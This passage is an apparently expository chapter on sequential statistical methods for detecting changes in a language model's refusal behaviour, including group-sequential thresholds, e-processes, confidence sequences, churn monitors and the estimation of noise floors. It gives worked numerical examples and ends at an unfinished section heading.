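A team that can commit to a schedule can use stricter thresholds at its planned looks, so that the chance of at least one false alarm across all of them is 5%. It then does not need a test that is valid at every moment. Statisticians developed this approach, called a group-sequential design, for clinical trials, in which a committee may check the results a few times before the trial ends.

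The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides 5% by the number of looks. With four looks, each test uses a threshold of 1.25%. This is stricter than necessary because it ignores the correlation between looks, so the overall false-alarm rate is about 3.5% rather than the intended 5%.

Stuart Pocock (1977) took the correlation into account and calculated the constant threshold that gives exactly 5% overall. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming (1979) proposed thresholds that start out very strict and relax as data accumulate. In their design, the test statistic at look k of K has to exceed C√(K/k) standard errors, where C is 2.024 for four looks. The p-value thresholds for four equally spaced looks are:

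| Look | Bonferroni | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0182 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0182 | 0.0042 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.0182 | 0.0194 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0.0182 | 0.0430 |

Pocock's design is better than O'Brien and Fleming's at detecting a large change early, but it is less sensitive at the final look. To keep 80% power with four looks, Pocock's design needs about 20% more data in total than a single test, while O'Brien and Fleming's needs only about 2% more. In the running example, a single test needs 537 prompts, O'Brien and Fleming's design about 550, and Pocock's about 645.

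Spreading the running example over a year shows the thresholds in use. The team records a snapshot of all 400 prompts in January, then repeats a different 100 of them each quarter and adds the flips to a running tally. It should not repeat all 400 every quarter and add up the results. If the model gave an unusual answer to a prompt in January, that prompt would probably flip four times in the same direction, and McNemar's test would count those flips as independent even though they all came from the same January answer.

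Suppose the tally reaches the familiar 24 flips towards refusal and 10 away from it at the end of the year:

| Quarter | Flips towards refusal, so far | Flips away, so far | p-value, chi-squared version | p-value, exact version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0.157 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 0.090 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 18 | 8 | 0.0499 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 24 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

Using the chi-squared version with an ordinary 5% threshold, the team would raise an alarm in the third quarter, but this rule has a false-alarm rate of about 12.6% over four looks. None of the three corrected designs would raise an alarm that quarter. In the fourth quarter, the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming designs would raise an alarm because the chi-squared p-value is below their thresholds, but it is still above Bonferroni's.

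### Small numbers of flips

The published thresholds assume a test statistic that can take any value, which a count of flips cannot. With eight flips in the first quarter, the smallest possible exact p-value is 0.0078, for a split of 8 to 0, and the next smallest is 0.070, for 7 to 1. Pocock's threshold of 0.0182 therefore has the same effect as a threshold of 0.0078. The first O'Brien–Fleming threshold is out of reach altogether, because it would take at least 16 flips, all in the same direction. These are the least lopsided splits that would raise an alarm with the exact test:

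| Quarter | Flips so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 to 0 | none possible |
| 2 | 17 | 14 to 3 | 15 to 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 20 to 6 | 20 to 6 |
| 4 | 34 | 25 to 9 | 24 to 10 |

The year's result of 24 to 10 just reaches the O'Brien–Fleming limit and misses the Pocock limit by one flip. Adding up the coin-toss probabilities over the four looks gives both designs an overall false-alarm rate of about 2.8% for these flip counts. The team planned for 5%, so both designs have less power than they could have had at that rate.

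The chi-squared version can err in the other direction. With O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, it raises an alarm when flips split 19 to 7 in the third quarter or 23 to 11 in the fourth, and the overall false-alarm rate rises to about 6.6%. With Pocock's threshold, the rate stays at 4.0%. A team that expects only a few dozen flips in a year should calculate the overall rate for its own counts before relying on a published table.

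### Alpha spending

Gordon Lan and David DeMets (1983) removed the need to fix the number of looks and their dates. The team chooses in advance a curve α(t) that gives the total false-alarm probability it may have used, or "spent", by the time it has collected a fraction t of the planned data. The curve starts at 0 and ends at 5%. One common choice, which behaves much like Pocock's design, is

α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

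One curve allows a total false-alarm probability of 1.79% by the end of the first quarter, 3.10% by the second, 4.14% by the third and 5% by the fourth. A curve that resembles O'Brien and Fleming's design allows 0.0015%, 0.31%, 1.93% and 5% at the same points. At each look, the team calculates the probability that an unchanged model would raise its first alarm there, then picks the most lenient threshold that keeps the running total of these probabilities on or below the curve.

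This method also recovers some of the power lost to whole-number counts, since any allowance left unused at one look carries over to later ones. With the first curve and the exact test, only a split of 8 to 0 fits the first quarter's allowance, and it uses 0.78%. In the second quarter, 14 to 3 adds 1.07%. Enough then remains to set the third-quarter limit at 19 to 7 instead of 20 to 6, which adds 2.13%, and the fourth-quarter limit at 24 to 10 instead of 25 to 9, which adds 1.00%. The total is 4.98%, and the year's result now raises an alarm.

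If the team decides in May to switch to monthly looks, it can read the new allowances off the same curve, provided the decision does not depend on the flips recorded so far. The calculation does not cover looks added because the tally seems close to the threshold. The team also has to know the planned total, because t is a share of it.

### When extra looks slip in

*Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (de la Peña, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated drug trials to show the effect of looking more often than planned. Each trial compared six doses with a control treatment. Every dose raised the response rate by exactly 5 percentage points, and a false alarm meant declaring that at least one dose raised it by more. The team calculated one threshold for five looks, at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 patients per group, and another for a single look at 500, both adjusted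 for the choice among six doses. They then applied each threshold more often than intended, from 100 patients per group onwards, in 60,000 simulated trials.

| When the team checked | Threshold for five looks | Threshold for one look |
|---|---|---|
| Only as planned | 4.53% | 4.78% |
| After every 10 patients per group | 7.77% | 20.91% |
| After every patient per group | 9.39% | 24.27% |

Constant checking roughly doubled the false-alarm rate of the five-look design and multiplied the single-look design's rate by five. A group-sequential threshold therefore gives some protection against a few unplanned looks, but it no longer keeps the rate below 5%.

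A team that can keep to its schedule will detect real effects more often with planned looks than with an anytime-valid test. When the best dose raised the response rate by 15 points, the five-look design detected an improvement of more than 5 points in 84.4% of trials, after an average of 308 patients per group. A single test at 500 patients detected it in 91.0%. De la Peña and colleagues' anytime-valid rule detected it in 57.1%, with an average of 370 patients, and its false-alarm rate of 1.35% was well below the allowed rate.

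Khosravi and Huo report the opposite ranking. They simulated 20 models on a benchmark of 5,000 questions and tried to identify the top three. Their anytime-valid test succeeded in 99% of runs and a Pocock design with ten looks in 56%. The comparison gave the anytime-valid test an advantage, because only that test accounted for the benchmark's finite number of questions. The drug trial offered no such advantage, so it is probably the better guide for a monitor that keeps collecting new responses.

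The harder problem is that a planned schedule ends while the model is still in use. After the fourth quarter, the team has used up its 5% false-alarm allowance. If it starts a new schedule with a new 5% every January, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. It could instead allow 2.5% in the first year and half as much each year after that, which keeps the total below 5% however long the monitor runs. But by the fifth year it would have less than 0.2% to divide among four looks, and only a very large change would raise an alarm.

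## What is an e-process, and why may it be checked at any time?

An e-process is a running statistic that the team can check after every reply for as long as it likes, while the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below 5%. It is easiest to understand as a bettor's money.

### Betting that the model has changed

A bettor suspects that the model has changed. She starts with 1 unit of money and bets on the direction of each flip before she sees it. A bookmaker believes that nothing has changed and that both directions are equally likely, so he offers even odds. The winning part of her bet doubles and the rest is lost. If she puts 70% of her money on a flip towards refusal and 30% on a flip away from it, a flip towards refusal multiplies her money by 1.4 and a flip away multiplies it by 0.6. If the bookmaker is right, the average factor is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1, so she can expect neither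 profit nor loss. For any share θ on refusal, the factors are 2θ and 2(1 − θ), which also average 1.

If the model has become more likely to refuse, most flips will be towards refusal and her money will tend to grow. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the bookmaker's odds, which represent the null hypothesis.

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The bettor's money after a fixed number of flips is one example. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes her money over time as a test martingale. This is a nonnegative sequence that starts at 1 and whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value.

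An e-process has to meet a weaker requirement than a test martingale. Its value must be an e-value at every stopping time, which is any time to stop that someone chooses using only the data seen so far. Every test martingale is an e-process, because no rule for leaving a fair game can make it profitable on average. The wider definition is useful when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities. The bettor then plays a separate game against each possibility, and the e-process is her smallest fortune across those games.

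*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) explains that the stricter property is sometimes worth having because it keeps the guarantee even if the process that generates the data changes partway through. The bets on flips have this property, so the share of prompts that flip can change from week to week without causing extra false alarms, as long as flips in the two directions remain equally likely.

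### Why the alarm threshold is 20

The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a bettor who starts with 1 unit in a fair game has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The proof takes only a few lines. Let her stop as soon as her money reaches 1/α, or after N flips if it has not done so by then. The game is fair, so her expected money when she stops is 1. In the runs where she reached the target she has at least 1/α, and in all the others she has at least 0. Therefore

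1 ≥ (1/α) × P(her money reaches 1/α within N flips)

and the probability is at most α. This is true for every N, so it is also true if she never has to stop.

For a 5% false-alarm rate, 1/α is 20. A team that raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. It can look every hour, skip a month, or add a look because the value is getting close to 20.

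The true rate is usually below 5%, because the proof leaves out two amounts: the excess over 20 that the bettor often has when she reaches it, and the money she may still have in runs that have not reached 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Ly and colleagues, 2026) calculates both amounts for tosses of a fair coin. A bettor who always puts 90% on heads has a 3.5% chance of reaching 20 within 50 tosses, and one who always puts 60% on heads has a 2.95% chance of reaching it within 150 tosses.

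A team willing to fix an end date can remove some of this slack by lowering the threshold. In the second example, a threshold of 13.15 keeps the false-alarm rate just under 5% over 150 tosses, and raises the power from 64% to 71% if the coin's true chance of heads is 60%. The guarantee no longer holds beyond 150 tosses. A group-sequential design involves the same trade-off.

### A running version of McNemar's test

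The bettor rarely knows in advance which way a model will drift, or how far. She can let the earlier flips decide her stakes. Suppose there have been m flips so far, b of them towards refusal. (Statisticians call the two responses to a flipped prompt a discordant pair.) She puts a share (b + 1)/(m + 2) of her money on refusal and the rest on the other direction. Before the first flip this share is one half, which amounts to no bet at all, and it then leans towards whichever direction is ahead. After m flips her money is

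E = 2ᵐ / ((m + 1) × C(m, b))

where C(m, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of m.

The same formula describes a bettor who divides her starting money evenly among all values of θ between 0 and 1 and never moves money between them. Statisticians call this a uniform mixture. The formula follows because the integral of θᵇ(1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ᵇ from 0 to 1 is 1/((m + 1) × C(m, b)). Kotawala uses nearly the same e-process, with 98 equally weighted values of θ.

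If all m flips go the same way, E is 2ᵐ/(m + 1), which is 16 after seven flips and 28.4 after eight. The monitor therefore needs at least eight flips to raise an alarm, compared with six for the exact McNemar test.

In the running example, 24 flips went towards refusal and 10 away from it, so E = 2³⁴/(35 × 131,128,140), or about 3.7. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.024 for the same flips. A team that had planned a single comparison would raise an alarm, and a team running an open-ended monitor would not.

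The table shows how close the monitor comes to a planned design in the quarterly version of the example. It gives E at the end of each quarter and the least lopsided split that would have raised an alarm. The last column repeats the limits for O'Brien and Fleming's design with the exact test.

| Quarter | Flips towards refusal and away, so far | E | Split needed for E to reach 20 | Split needed by O'Brien–Fleming |
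|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 2 | 1.02 | 8 to 0 | none possible |
| 2 | 12 to 5 | 1.18 | 15 to 2 | 15 to 2 |
| 3 | 18 to 8 | 1.59 | 21 to 5 | 20 to 6 |
| 4 | 24 to 10 | 3.74 | 26 to 8 | 24 to 10 |

The monitor's limits are at most two flips stricter than the planned design's. With these flip counts, an unchanged model would set off the monitor at one of the four looks about 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the planned design. The monitor's rate is lower because it must also allow for false alarms at looks between the quarters and in all later years. If the team continued with new prompts and the flips kept the same proportions, E would pass 20 after about 55 flips.

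### How the choice of bet affects power

The average factor is 1 for every θ, so any bet keeps the false-alarm guarantee as long as the bettor places it before she sees the flip. A poor bet only makes a real change harder to detect. The table shows how much money different bettors would have after the running example and after eight flips towards refusal.

| Bet | After 24 flips towards refusal and 10 away | After 8 flips towards refusal and none away |
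|---|---|---|
| Always 60% on refusal | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Always 70% on refusal | 19.4 | 14.8 |
| Always 90% on refusal | 0.14 | 110 |
| Half the money always 60% on refusal, half always 40% | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Uniform mixture | 3.7 | 28.4 |

The best constant share for the running example is 24/34, or 70.6%, which would have ended the year at 19.5. So no constant bet could have finished above 20, even one chosen with advance knowledge of the final proportion. The uniform mixture ends with about a fifth as much because it spreads its bets across drifts of every size in both directions.

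Suppose that after an update 70% of flips go towards refusal. If a bettor stakes 70% on refusal, the logarithm of her money grows by an average of 0.082 per flip, so her money reaches 20 after about 36 flips. A bettor who stakes 60% needs about 49 flips. One who stakes 90% loses money in the long run, even though she has the direction right. Betting the true proportion maximises the expected logarithm of the money, an old result from gambling theory that Ramdas and colleagues use as their standard for a good e-process.

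They also warn against "betting the farm". A bettor who puts all her money on refusal goes bankrupt at the first flip in the other direction, and no later evidence can restore her money. The uniform mixture avoids this because it always keeps some money on both directions.

The choice among sensible mixtures seems to matter little. When Kotawala replaced the uniform mixture with one that favours values of θ near one half, or with the 60% and 40% pair from the table, the time to an alarm changed by at most about 8%.

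A team can also change its betting strategy partway through, as long as the new strategy applies only to future flips. If it runs five strategies at once, it can report the average of their e-values. An average of e-values is itself an e-value, even when they all come from the same data, provided the team chose the weights beforehand. The team cannot report only the highest of the five, because that amounts to betting after seeing the result.

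### E-values compared with p-values

A small p-value and a large e-value both count against the null hypothesis, but their guarantees differ. If nothing has changed, a p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, while an e-value has an average of at most 1. Converting either one into the other loses evidence.

An e-value can be turned into a p-value by dividing 1 by it and capping the result at 1. Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that no other rule does better for all e-values. The 3.7 from the running example becomes a p-value of 0.27, which is much weaker evidence than the 0.024 that the exact McNemar test gives for the same flips. With an e-process, the team can divide 1 by the highest value so far, even if the process has since fallen, and the resulting p-value is valid at any time.

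The opposite conversion, from a p-value to an e-value, uses a calibrator, a decreasing function of the p-value whose average from 0 to 1 is at most 1. A common choice is 1/(2√p). It turns a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value of only 2.2, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006. Converting a p-value of 0.024 to an e-value and back gives about 0.31.

A related family of calibrators has the form κp^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1. For a p-value of 0.05, the largest value across all κ is 2.5. This maximum, known as the Vovk–Sellke bound, shows how little evidence a p-value of 0.05 represents on this scale, but it is not itself an e-value because the choice of κ depends on the data. Converting a McNemar p-value at every look doesn't create an e-process either, because each p-value is valid only for a single planned look.

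The main practical advantage of e-values is that a team can carry evidence forward. If the monitor ends the year with an e-value of 3.7 and new prompts multiply it by 6 the following year, it reaches 22 and the team can raise an alarm. P-values can't be multiplied in this way, because when nothing has changed, the product of two independent p-values can fall below 0.05 as much as 20% of the time.

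*How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) describes an ordinary sequential test as an e-process rounded down to either 0 or 1/α. Values of 3.7 and 0.1 both round to "no alarm", but 3.7 suggests that the team should keep collecting data. Reporting E itself is therefore more informative.

### When the odds are fair

The guarantee requires that, if the model has not changed, each new flip is equally likely to go either way, given the past. As with McNemar's test, prompts can still differ in how often the model refuses them.

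Here "the past" means the directions of the earlier flips. It can't include the model's January answer to the next prompt. If the model answered that prompt in January, the only possible flip is towards refusal, so a bettor who looked up the January answer would win every time. The team therefore has to choose the order of the prompts and the betting rule without using the January labels.

Prompts that flip together also break the condition. Suppose the panel has four wordings of each question, and all four always flip at once. Two flipped questions then produce eight flips. Even if the model is unchanged, all eight go the same way half the time, which raises E to 28.4 and triggers a false alarm. Giving each question a single label, as for McNemar's test, prevents this.

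Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, point out that nobody can confirm independence from a finished table of scores. Using different random seeds does not ensure it, since two runs can share a cache or some other state on the provider's servers. They recommend treating each complete run as one observation when the data collection method gives no reason to expect independence between prompts. In a drift monitor, this would mean one bet per snapshot instead of one per flip. Evidence would build up more slowly, and the snapshots would still have to be independent.

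Their work also shows why the null hypothesis needs careful wording. In the earlier example, an update makes a model stricter about medical questions and more relaxed about legal ones without changing its overall refusal rate. A bettor who noticed this pattern in earlier snapshots could bet towards refusal on medical prompts and away from it on legal ones, and her wealth would grow enough to raise an alarm. That alarm would be correct if the null hypothesis was that no answer had changed, but false if it was that the overall rate had not changed.

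Gao and colleagues see the same problem on leaderboards, where the claim tested is about an average. Two open models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and MiMo-7B-RL, have almost the same average score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but each is better on different questions. In simulations with such differences, methods that bet question by question produced too many false claims about the average. Gao and colleagues avoid this by making the stake on each block of questions proportional to the block's weight in the benchmark.

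Comparing the same prompts every week with a single January snapshot also breaks the condition, so the quarterly design repeated each prompt only once.

### What open-ended monitoring costs

Kotawala tested the e-process in simulations based on two comparisons of real models, with accuracy gaps of 2.4 and 7.8 percentage points. With 600 trials for each, the e-process raised a false alarm in 3.5% and 4.3% of trials when there was no gap. When the gap was real, it raised an alarm in at least 97% of trials. On average it needed 1.84 to 2.32 times N*, the number of questions that gives a single planned test 80% power.

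If the same ratio applied to the running example, the monitor would need about 1,000 to 1,250 prompts on average to detect a 3.5-point rise in refusals, compared with 537 for one planned look. At the same churn, a change twice as large needs about a quarter of the data, so the monitor would typically detect it within about half of the 537 prompts.

Kotawala also applied the stricter standard to the leaderboard gaps described earlier. Among the 40 comparisons of open models, the number of unresolved gaps rose from 11 to 14. Among the nine neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro, it rose from 4 to 5.

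In the additional MMLU-Pro pair, ranked fifth and sixth, one model alone was right on 1,680 questions and the other alone on 1,454, with an exact p-value of 0.00006. Kotawala writes that these data fail to cross the anytime-valid threshold, but the formula for E gives about 78 and the threshold is 20, so the e-process would have detected this difference. The pair is unresolved only in the sense that MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, and a benchmark would need about 12,400 to have 80% power for a gap of this size under continuous monitoring.

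Medical data show a similar contrast between strong and borderline results. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) reanalyses patients' weight changes in three groups, adding one patient at a time. An ordinary t-test, which checks whether the average change differs from zero, gave p-values of 0.0007 for one treatment and 0.035 for another. Two different e-processes detected the first effect, sometimes before the last patient was added, but neither detected the second. If the second effect is real, a researcher using an e-process could keep collecting data until the effect became clear, which the t-test does not allow.

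With very few discordant prompts, no choice of bet can produce a large e-value. Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* compares ways of running a language model under a time limit, such as giving one quick answer or sampling several and choosing among them. A response counts as a success if it is correct and arrives before the deadline. The apparent winner varied with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached an e-value of 20. The largest was 3.675, from only three discordant prompts out of 120.

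At even odds, money can at most double with each flip, so three flips can never produce more than 8. Even a bettor who stakes everything on the right direction needs five flips to reach 20. Gao also calculates that correcting for the full set of comparisons would raise the threshold to 1,440, which the uniform mixture would need 15 flips in the same direction to reach. A study with so few discordant prompts could not have detected a difference of any size, so its results are little evidence about whether the methods differ.

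### A running interval for the net change

An alarm doesn't show how large a change is, so a team will also want an interval for the net change that it can update as data arrive. Ordinary confidence intervals are not suitable for this. Zhou, Ye and colleagues note in *CELEUS* that some methods for evaluating language models keep updating an interval and stop once it is narrow enough. A nominal 95% interval may then contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

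A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a probability of at least 95%. To construct one, imagine a separate bookmaker for every possible value of q, the probability that a flip goes towards refusal. Against the bookmaker who believes in a particular q, the bettor with the uniform mixture has

E(q) = 1 / ((m + 1) × C(m, b) × qᵇ(1 − q)ᵐ⁻ᵇ)

Setting q to one half gives the earlier formula. At any moment, the interval contains every q for which E(q) is below 20. It excludes the true q only if E(q) reaches 20 at that value, and by Ville's inequality the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%.

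In the running example, the continuous-monitoring interval for q runs from 45% to 90%. The net change equals the churn multiplied by 2q − 1, so with a churn of 8.5%, the refusal rate may have changed by anything from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 6.7 points. The ordinary 95% interval for a single planned look runs from a rise of 0.7 points to one of 6.3 points. Only the continuous-monitoring interval for the net change includes zero, so that monitor has not raised an alarm.

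This calculation treats the observed churn as exact. A stricter method scores each prompt +1 for a flip towards refusal, −1 for a flip away and 0 for no flip, then bets on the score. To test a possible net change d, the bettor multiplies her money by 1 + λ(score − d) after each prompt, where the stake λ is small enough that the factor can't be negative. If d is the true net change, the average factor is 1. The interval contains every d for which her money has not yet reached 20.

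Teams that use fresh prompts on each date have no pairs to compare, but they can still construct a confidence sequence. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) builds an e-value from each block of outcomes in two separate groups and multiplies these e-values as new blocks arrive. *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (2023) extends the approach to data divided into subgroups, such as medical and legal prompts in a refusal monitor. If the subgroups behave alike, the method can use results from one to narrow the interval for another, and the interval remains valid even if they behave differently.

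The interval for q assumes that q stayed constant over the whole period. If the model changed in October, no single q applies to the year, and a running total from January mixes nine months of the old behaviour with three months of the new.

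## How does a churn monitor work, and what baseline does it need?

A churn monitor bets on whether each prompt flips. Its null hypothesis is that churn is no higher than the noise floor, q₀. The directional e-process bets only on which way each flip goes, so it isn't expected to grow if 15% of the panel flips but the two directions balance.

### Betting on whether a prompt flips

Let F be 1 if a prompt flips and 0 if it doesn't. After n prompts, a bettor who started with 1 unit has

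W = (1 + λ₁(F₁ − q₀)) × (1 + λ₂(F₂ − q₀)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Fₙ − q₀))

She can change her stake λ from prompt to prompt, but only using earlier results. Each factor averages 1 if the chance of a flip is q₀, and at most 1 if the chance is lower and λ isn't negative. W is therefore an e-process, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the model hasn't changed.

The stake λ can range from 0 to 1/q₀. Above 1/q₀, a prompt that didn't flip would put the bettor in debt, and at exactly 1/q₀ it would leave her with no money. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, therefore keep λ strictly below 1/q₀ when they use the same product to monitor error rates. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, prove that every test martingale for the mean of a bounded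 quantity has this form, so choosing a monitor means choosing λ.

If the true flip rate is r, the best fixed stake is

λ = (r − q₀) / (q₀(1 − q₀))

This value maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's money. A flip then multiplies her money by r/q₀, and a prompt that stays the same multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − q₀). W becomes a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data if churn is r divided by the probability of the data if churn is q₀.

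Suppose the noise floor for the running example is 4% and the team tunes its bet in advance to a churn of 8%. This makes the stake 1.04, so each flip doubles the money and each unflipped prompt multiplies it by 0.92/0.96, or about 0.958. With 34 flips in 400 prompts, the e-value is 2³⁴ × (0.92/0.96)³⁶⁶, or about 2,950. The table compares the two monitors on both invented panels.

| Flips towards refusal and away | Directional e-value | Churn e-value, floor 4% |
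|---|---|---|
| 24 and 10 | 3.7 | 2,950 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.16 | 600 billion |

If the floor is 4%, both panels give overwhelming evidence that answers changed, but little evidence that the refusal rate did.

The churn monitor is also fast. At a true churn of 8.5%, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.020 per prompt, so it takes about 150 prompts on average to reach 3.0, the logarithm of 20. The true average is slightly higher because the last flip usually carries the money past 20.

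A simpler rule would raise an alarm whenever the average churn so far exceeds a threshold. Timans and colleagues tested a similar rule, based on average error instead of churn, on an image classifier that received a growing share of unfamiliar pictures. The rule raised many false alarms, while the betting monitor stayed within its false-alarm limit but reacted later.

### Choosing the stake

A bet tuned to 8% makes money in the long run only if the true churn is above about 5.8%. If the true churn is 6%, the alarm takes nearly 1,900 prompts to go off. The team can hedge by splitting the starting money evenly among bets tuned to every rate from 4% to 20%. In the running example, this mixture ends at about 690, compared with 3,150 for the best fixed bet chosen with hindsight.

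Another option is to estimate r from earlier prompts. Timans and colleagues use an approximation from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, λ = (m − q₀)/(s² + (m − q₀)²), where m and s² are the mean and variance of the results so far. They set λ to zero if m is below q₀ and cap it at half the maximum stake. This rule is cautious for flips. At an observed churn of 8%, it gives a stake of 0.53, about half the best value.

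A cautious bet loses less money while the model is unchanged. If an unchanged model produces the expected 16 flips in 400 prompts, the bet tuned to 8% multiplies the money by about 0.005. If the model changed after that snapshot, the monitor would need about 260 more prompts to detect it than if the change had come at the start. An adaptive stake loses less because it shrinks when churn stays near the floor.

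Careful labelling is expensive, so the team may also want to choose which prompts to label. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) applies the same betting product to decisions about model updates and lets the team sample some prompts with higher probability than others. As with the stake, the sampling probabilities can depend only on earlier results. The method corrects for the uneven sampling, so a prompt that the team is twice as likely to choose counts for half as much.

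### Prompts with different flip rates

Some prompts flip far more often than others, so q₀ is an average over the panel. The guarantee still holds if the prompts are independent. Suppose one prompt never flips and another flips 8% of the time. With a stake of 1.04, their average factors are 0.958 and 1.042, which multiply to 0.998. A product of positive numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal, so unequal flip rates make the churn monitor slightly more conservative.

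This argument holds only if the stake stays the same throughout each snapshot and the team looks only after complete snapshots. If the prompts that flip most readily came first, the early flip rate would be above q₀, and a team that looked partway through could see a misleadingly high amount of money. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) note in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that the betting method assumes a common mean, and they use a different bound when the mean may vary over time. A team that wants to check after every prompt can draw each prompt at random from a large pool, so that every draw has the same average flip rate.

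### Measuring the noise floor

To estimate the noise floor, a team sends each call twice to a model it has good reason to think is unchanged, and counts the flips. With more than two calls per prompt, it can use the share of pairs that disagree. For example, if the model refuses a prompt in one of five calls, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, so the estimated flip rate for that prompt is 40%.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using five random seeds. At temperature 0, which is meant to make word choice non-random, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) across the five seeds. At temperature 1, the range was 13% to 24%. These figures are higher than churn between two snapshots, because a prompt counts if even one of its five labels differs. When the five labels aren't all the same,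 40% to 80% of the pairs disagree. The lowest figure, 5%, therefore corresponds to churn of roughly 2% to 4%.

Some of this noise came from the language model Larsen used to label the responses. The labeller alone caused at least 9 of the 81 flips recorded for one model at temperature 0. A monitor that uses the same labeller should include the labelling noise in its floor.

Teams should measure the floor on the model they are monitoring, because it varies between models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares two runs of several models and finds flips in 221 of 4,116 results (5.4%), with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 10.9%. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) tests small models that could decline to answer questions about social stereotypes. Between two runs of an unchanged model, from under 1% to 27% of its refusals became stereotyped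 answers. These percentages are shares of refusals, not of all prompts, so they aren't directly comparable with churn. Rath reports changes after training only as an excess over each model's own floor.

The floor also depends on the prompts. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 (2026) rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in the first run and 8 in the retest, but its verdict changed on 7 of them. No verdict changed on the valid versions of the same 18 problems. A floor measured on easy prompts would be far too low for a panel of borderline ones. Larsen found a similar concentration, in which 89% of copyright-related prompts fell below the stability threshold but none of the self-harm prompts did, though there were only 15 self-harm prompts.

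Differences in wording are a poor substitute for flips, because wording changes much more often than correctness. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical calls to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The number of distinct replies was 24% of the number of calls at temperature 0 and 99% at temperature 0.7. The experiment excluded refusals and counted every paraphrase as a distinct reply. Zahran and colleagues changed the date in the system prompt and compared each pair of answers. The text differed in 38% to 81% of pairs, depending on the model, but the score changed in only 3% to 16%.

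Repeated calls also need realistic timing. When Zahran and colleagues kept the date and settings fixed, reruns were identical to the last byte, so two runs on the same afternoon would have given a floor of zero. Changing the date by one day changed 4.3% of results, and a daily monitor with a floor of zero would have mistaken this ordinary variation for drift. A team that compares snapshots a week apart should measure its floor from calls about a week apart, at a time when it can rule out a real change. Ruling out a change is hard for a model behind an API, and a longer gap between repeats increases the risk that the floor includes some of the drift it should help detect.

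### When the floor is only an estimate

Suppose the team calls its 400-prompt panel twice, sees 16 flips and sets q₀ to 4%. If the true floor is 6%, there is about a 5% chance of seeing 16 or fewer flips. The e-process tuned to 8% would then grow even though the model hadn't changed, and it would raise a false alarm after about 1,900 prompts, or five snapshots. More monitoring wouldn't correct the mistake, because each new snapshot would seem to confirm the excess churn.

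*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) reports a similar gap in its own monitor, whose false-alarm bound assumes known parameters. In its simulation, the false-alarm rate before any change was 2.5%, within the 5% allowed. That is reassuring for the simulated case but doesn't guarantee that the bound holds when the parameters are unknown.

Podkopaev and Ramdas replace the estimated floor with an upper confidence bound and divide the false-alarm allowance between the baseline and the monitor. With an overall α of 5%, the team could calculate a bound that has at most a 2.5% chance of falling below the true floor and use the other 2.5% for monitoring, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 40. A false alarm can happen only if the bound is too low or the e-process reaches 40 despite a valid bound, so its probability is at most 5%.

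This protection weakens the evidence considerably when the baseline sample is small. For 16 flips in 400 prompts, the observed rate is 4%, but the upper bound is about 6.4%. With 6.4% as the floor, even the best stake chosen with hindsight gives the running example an e-value below 4. The seemingly overwhelming evidence found earlier depended on treating 4% as exact.

Repeating the baseline runs recovers much of the lost power. If the team runs the panel in ten independent pairs and sees 160 flips in 4,000 comparisons, the estimated flip rate is still 4%, but its upper bound falls to about 4.7%. The bet tuned to 8% then gives an e-value of about 200, well above the threshold of 40. This baseline takes 8,000 calls, twenty times as many as one snapshot.

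*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* gives a reason to spread those calls out. With only two runs, you can't tell whether something shifted all the answers in one of them, and an interval that treats thousands of results as independent would leave out this uncertainty. Running ten pairs on ten different days is much more informative than running them all in an hour.

### Subtracting the noise on both sides

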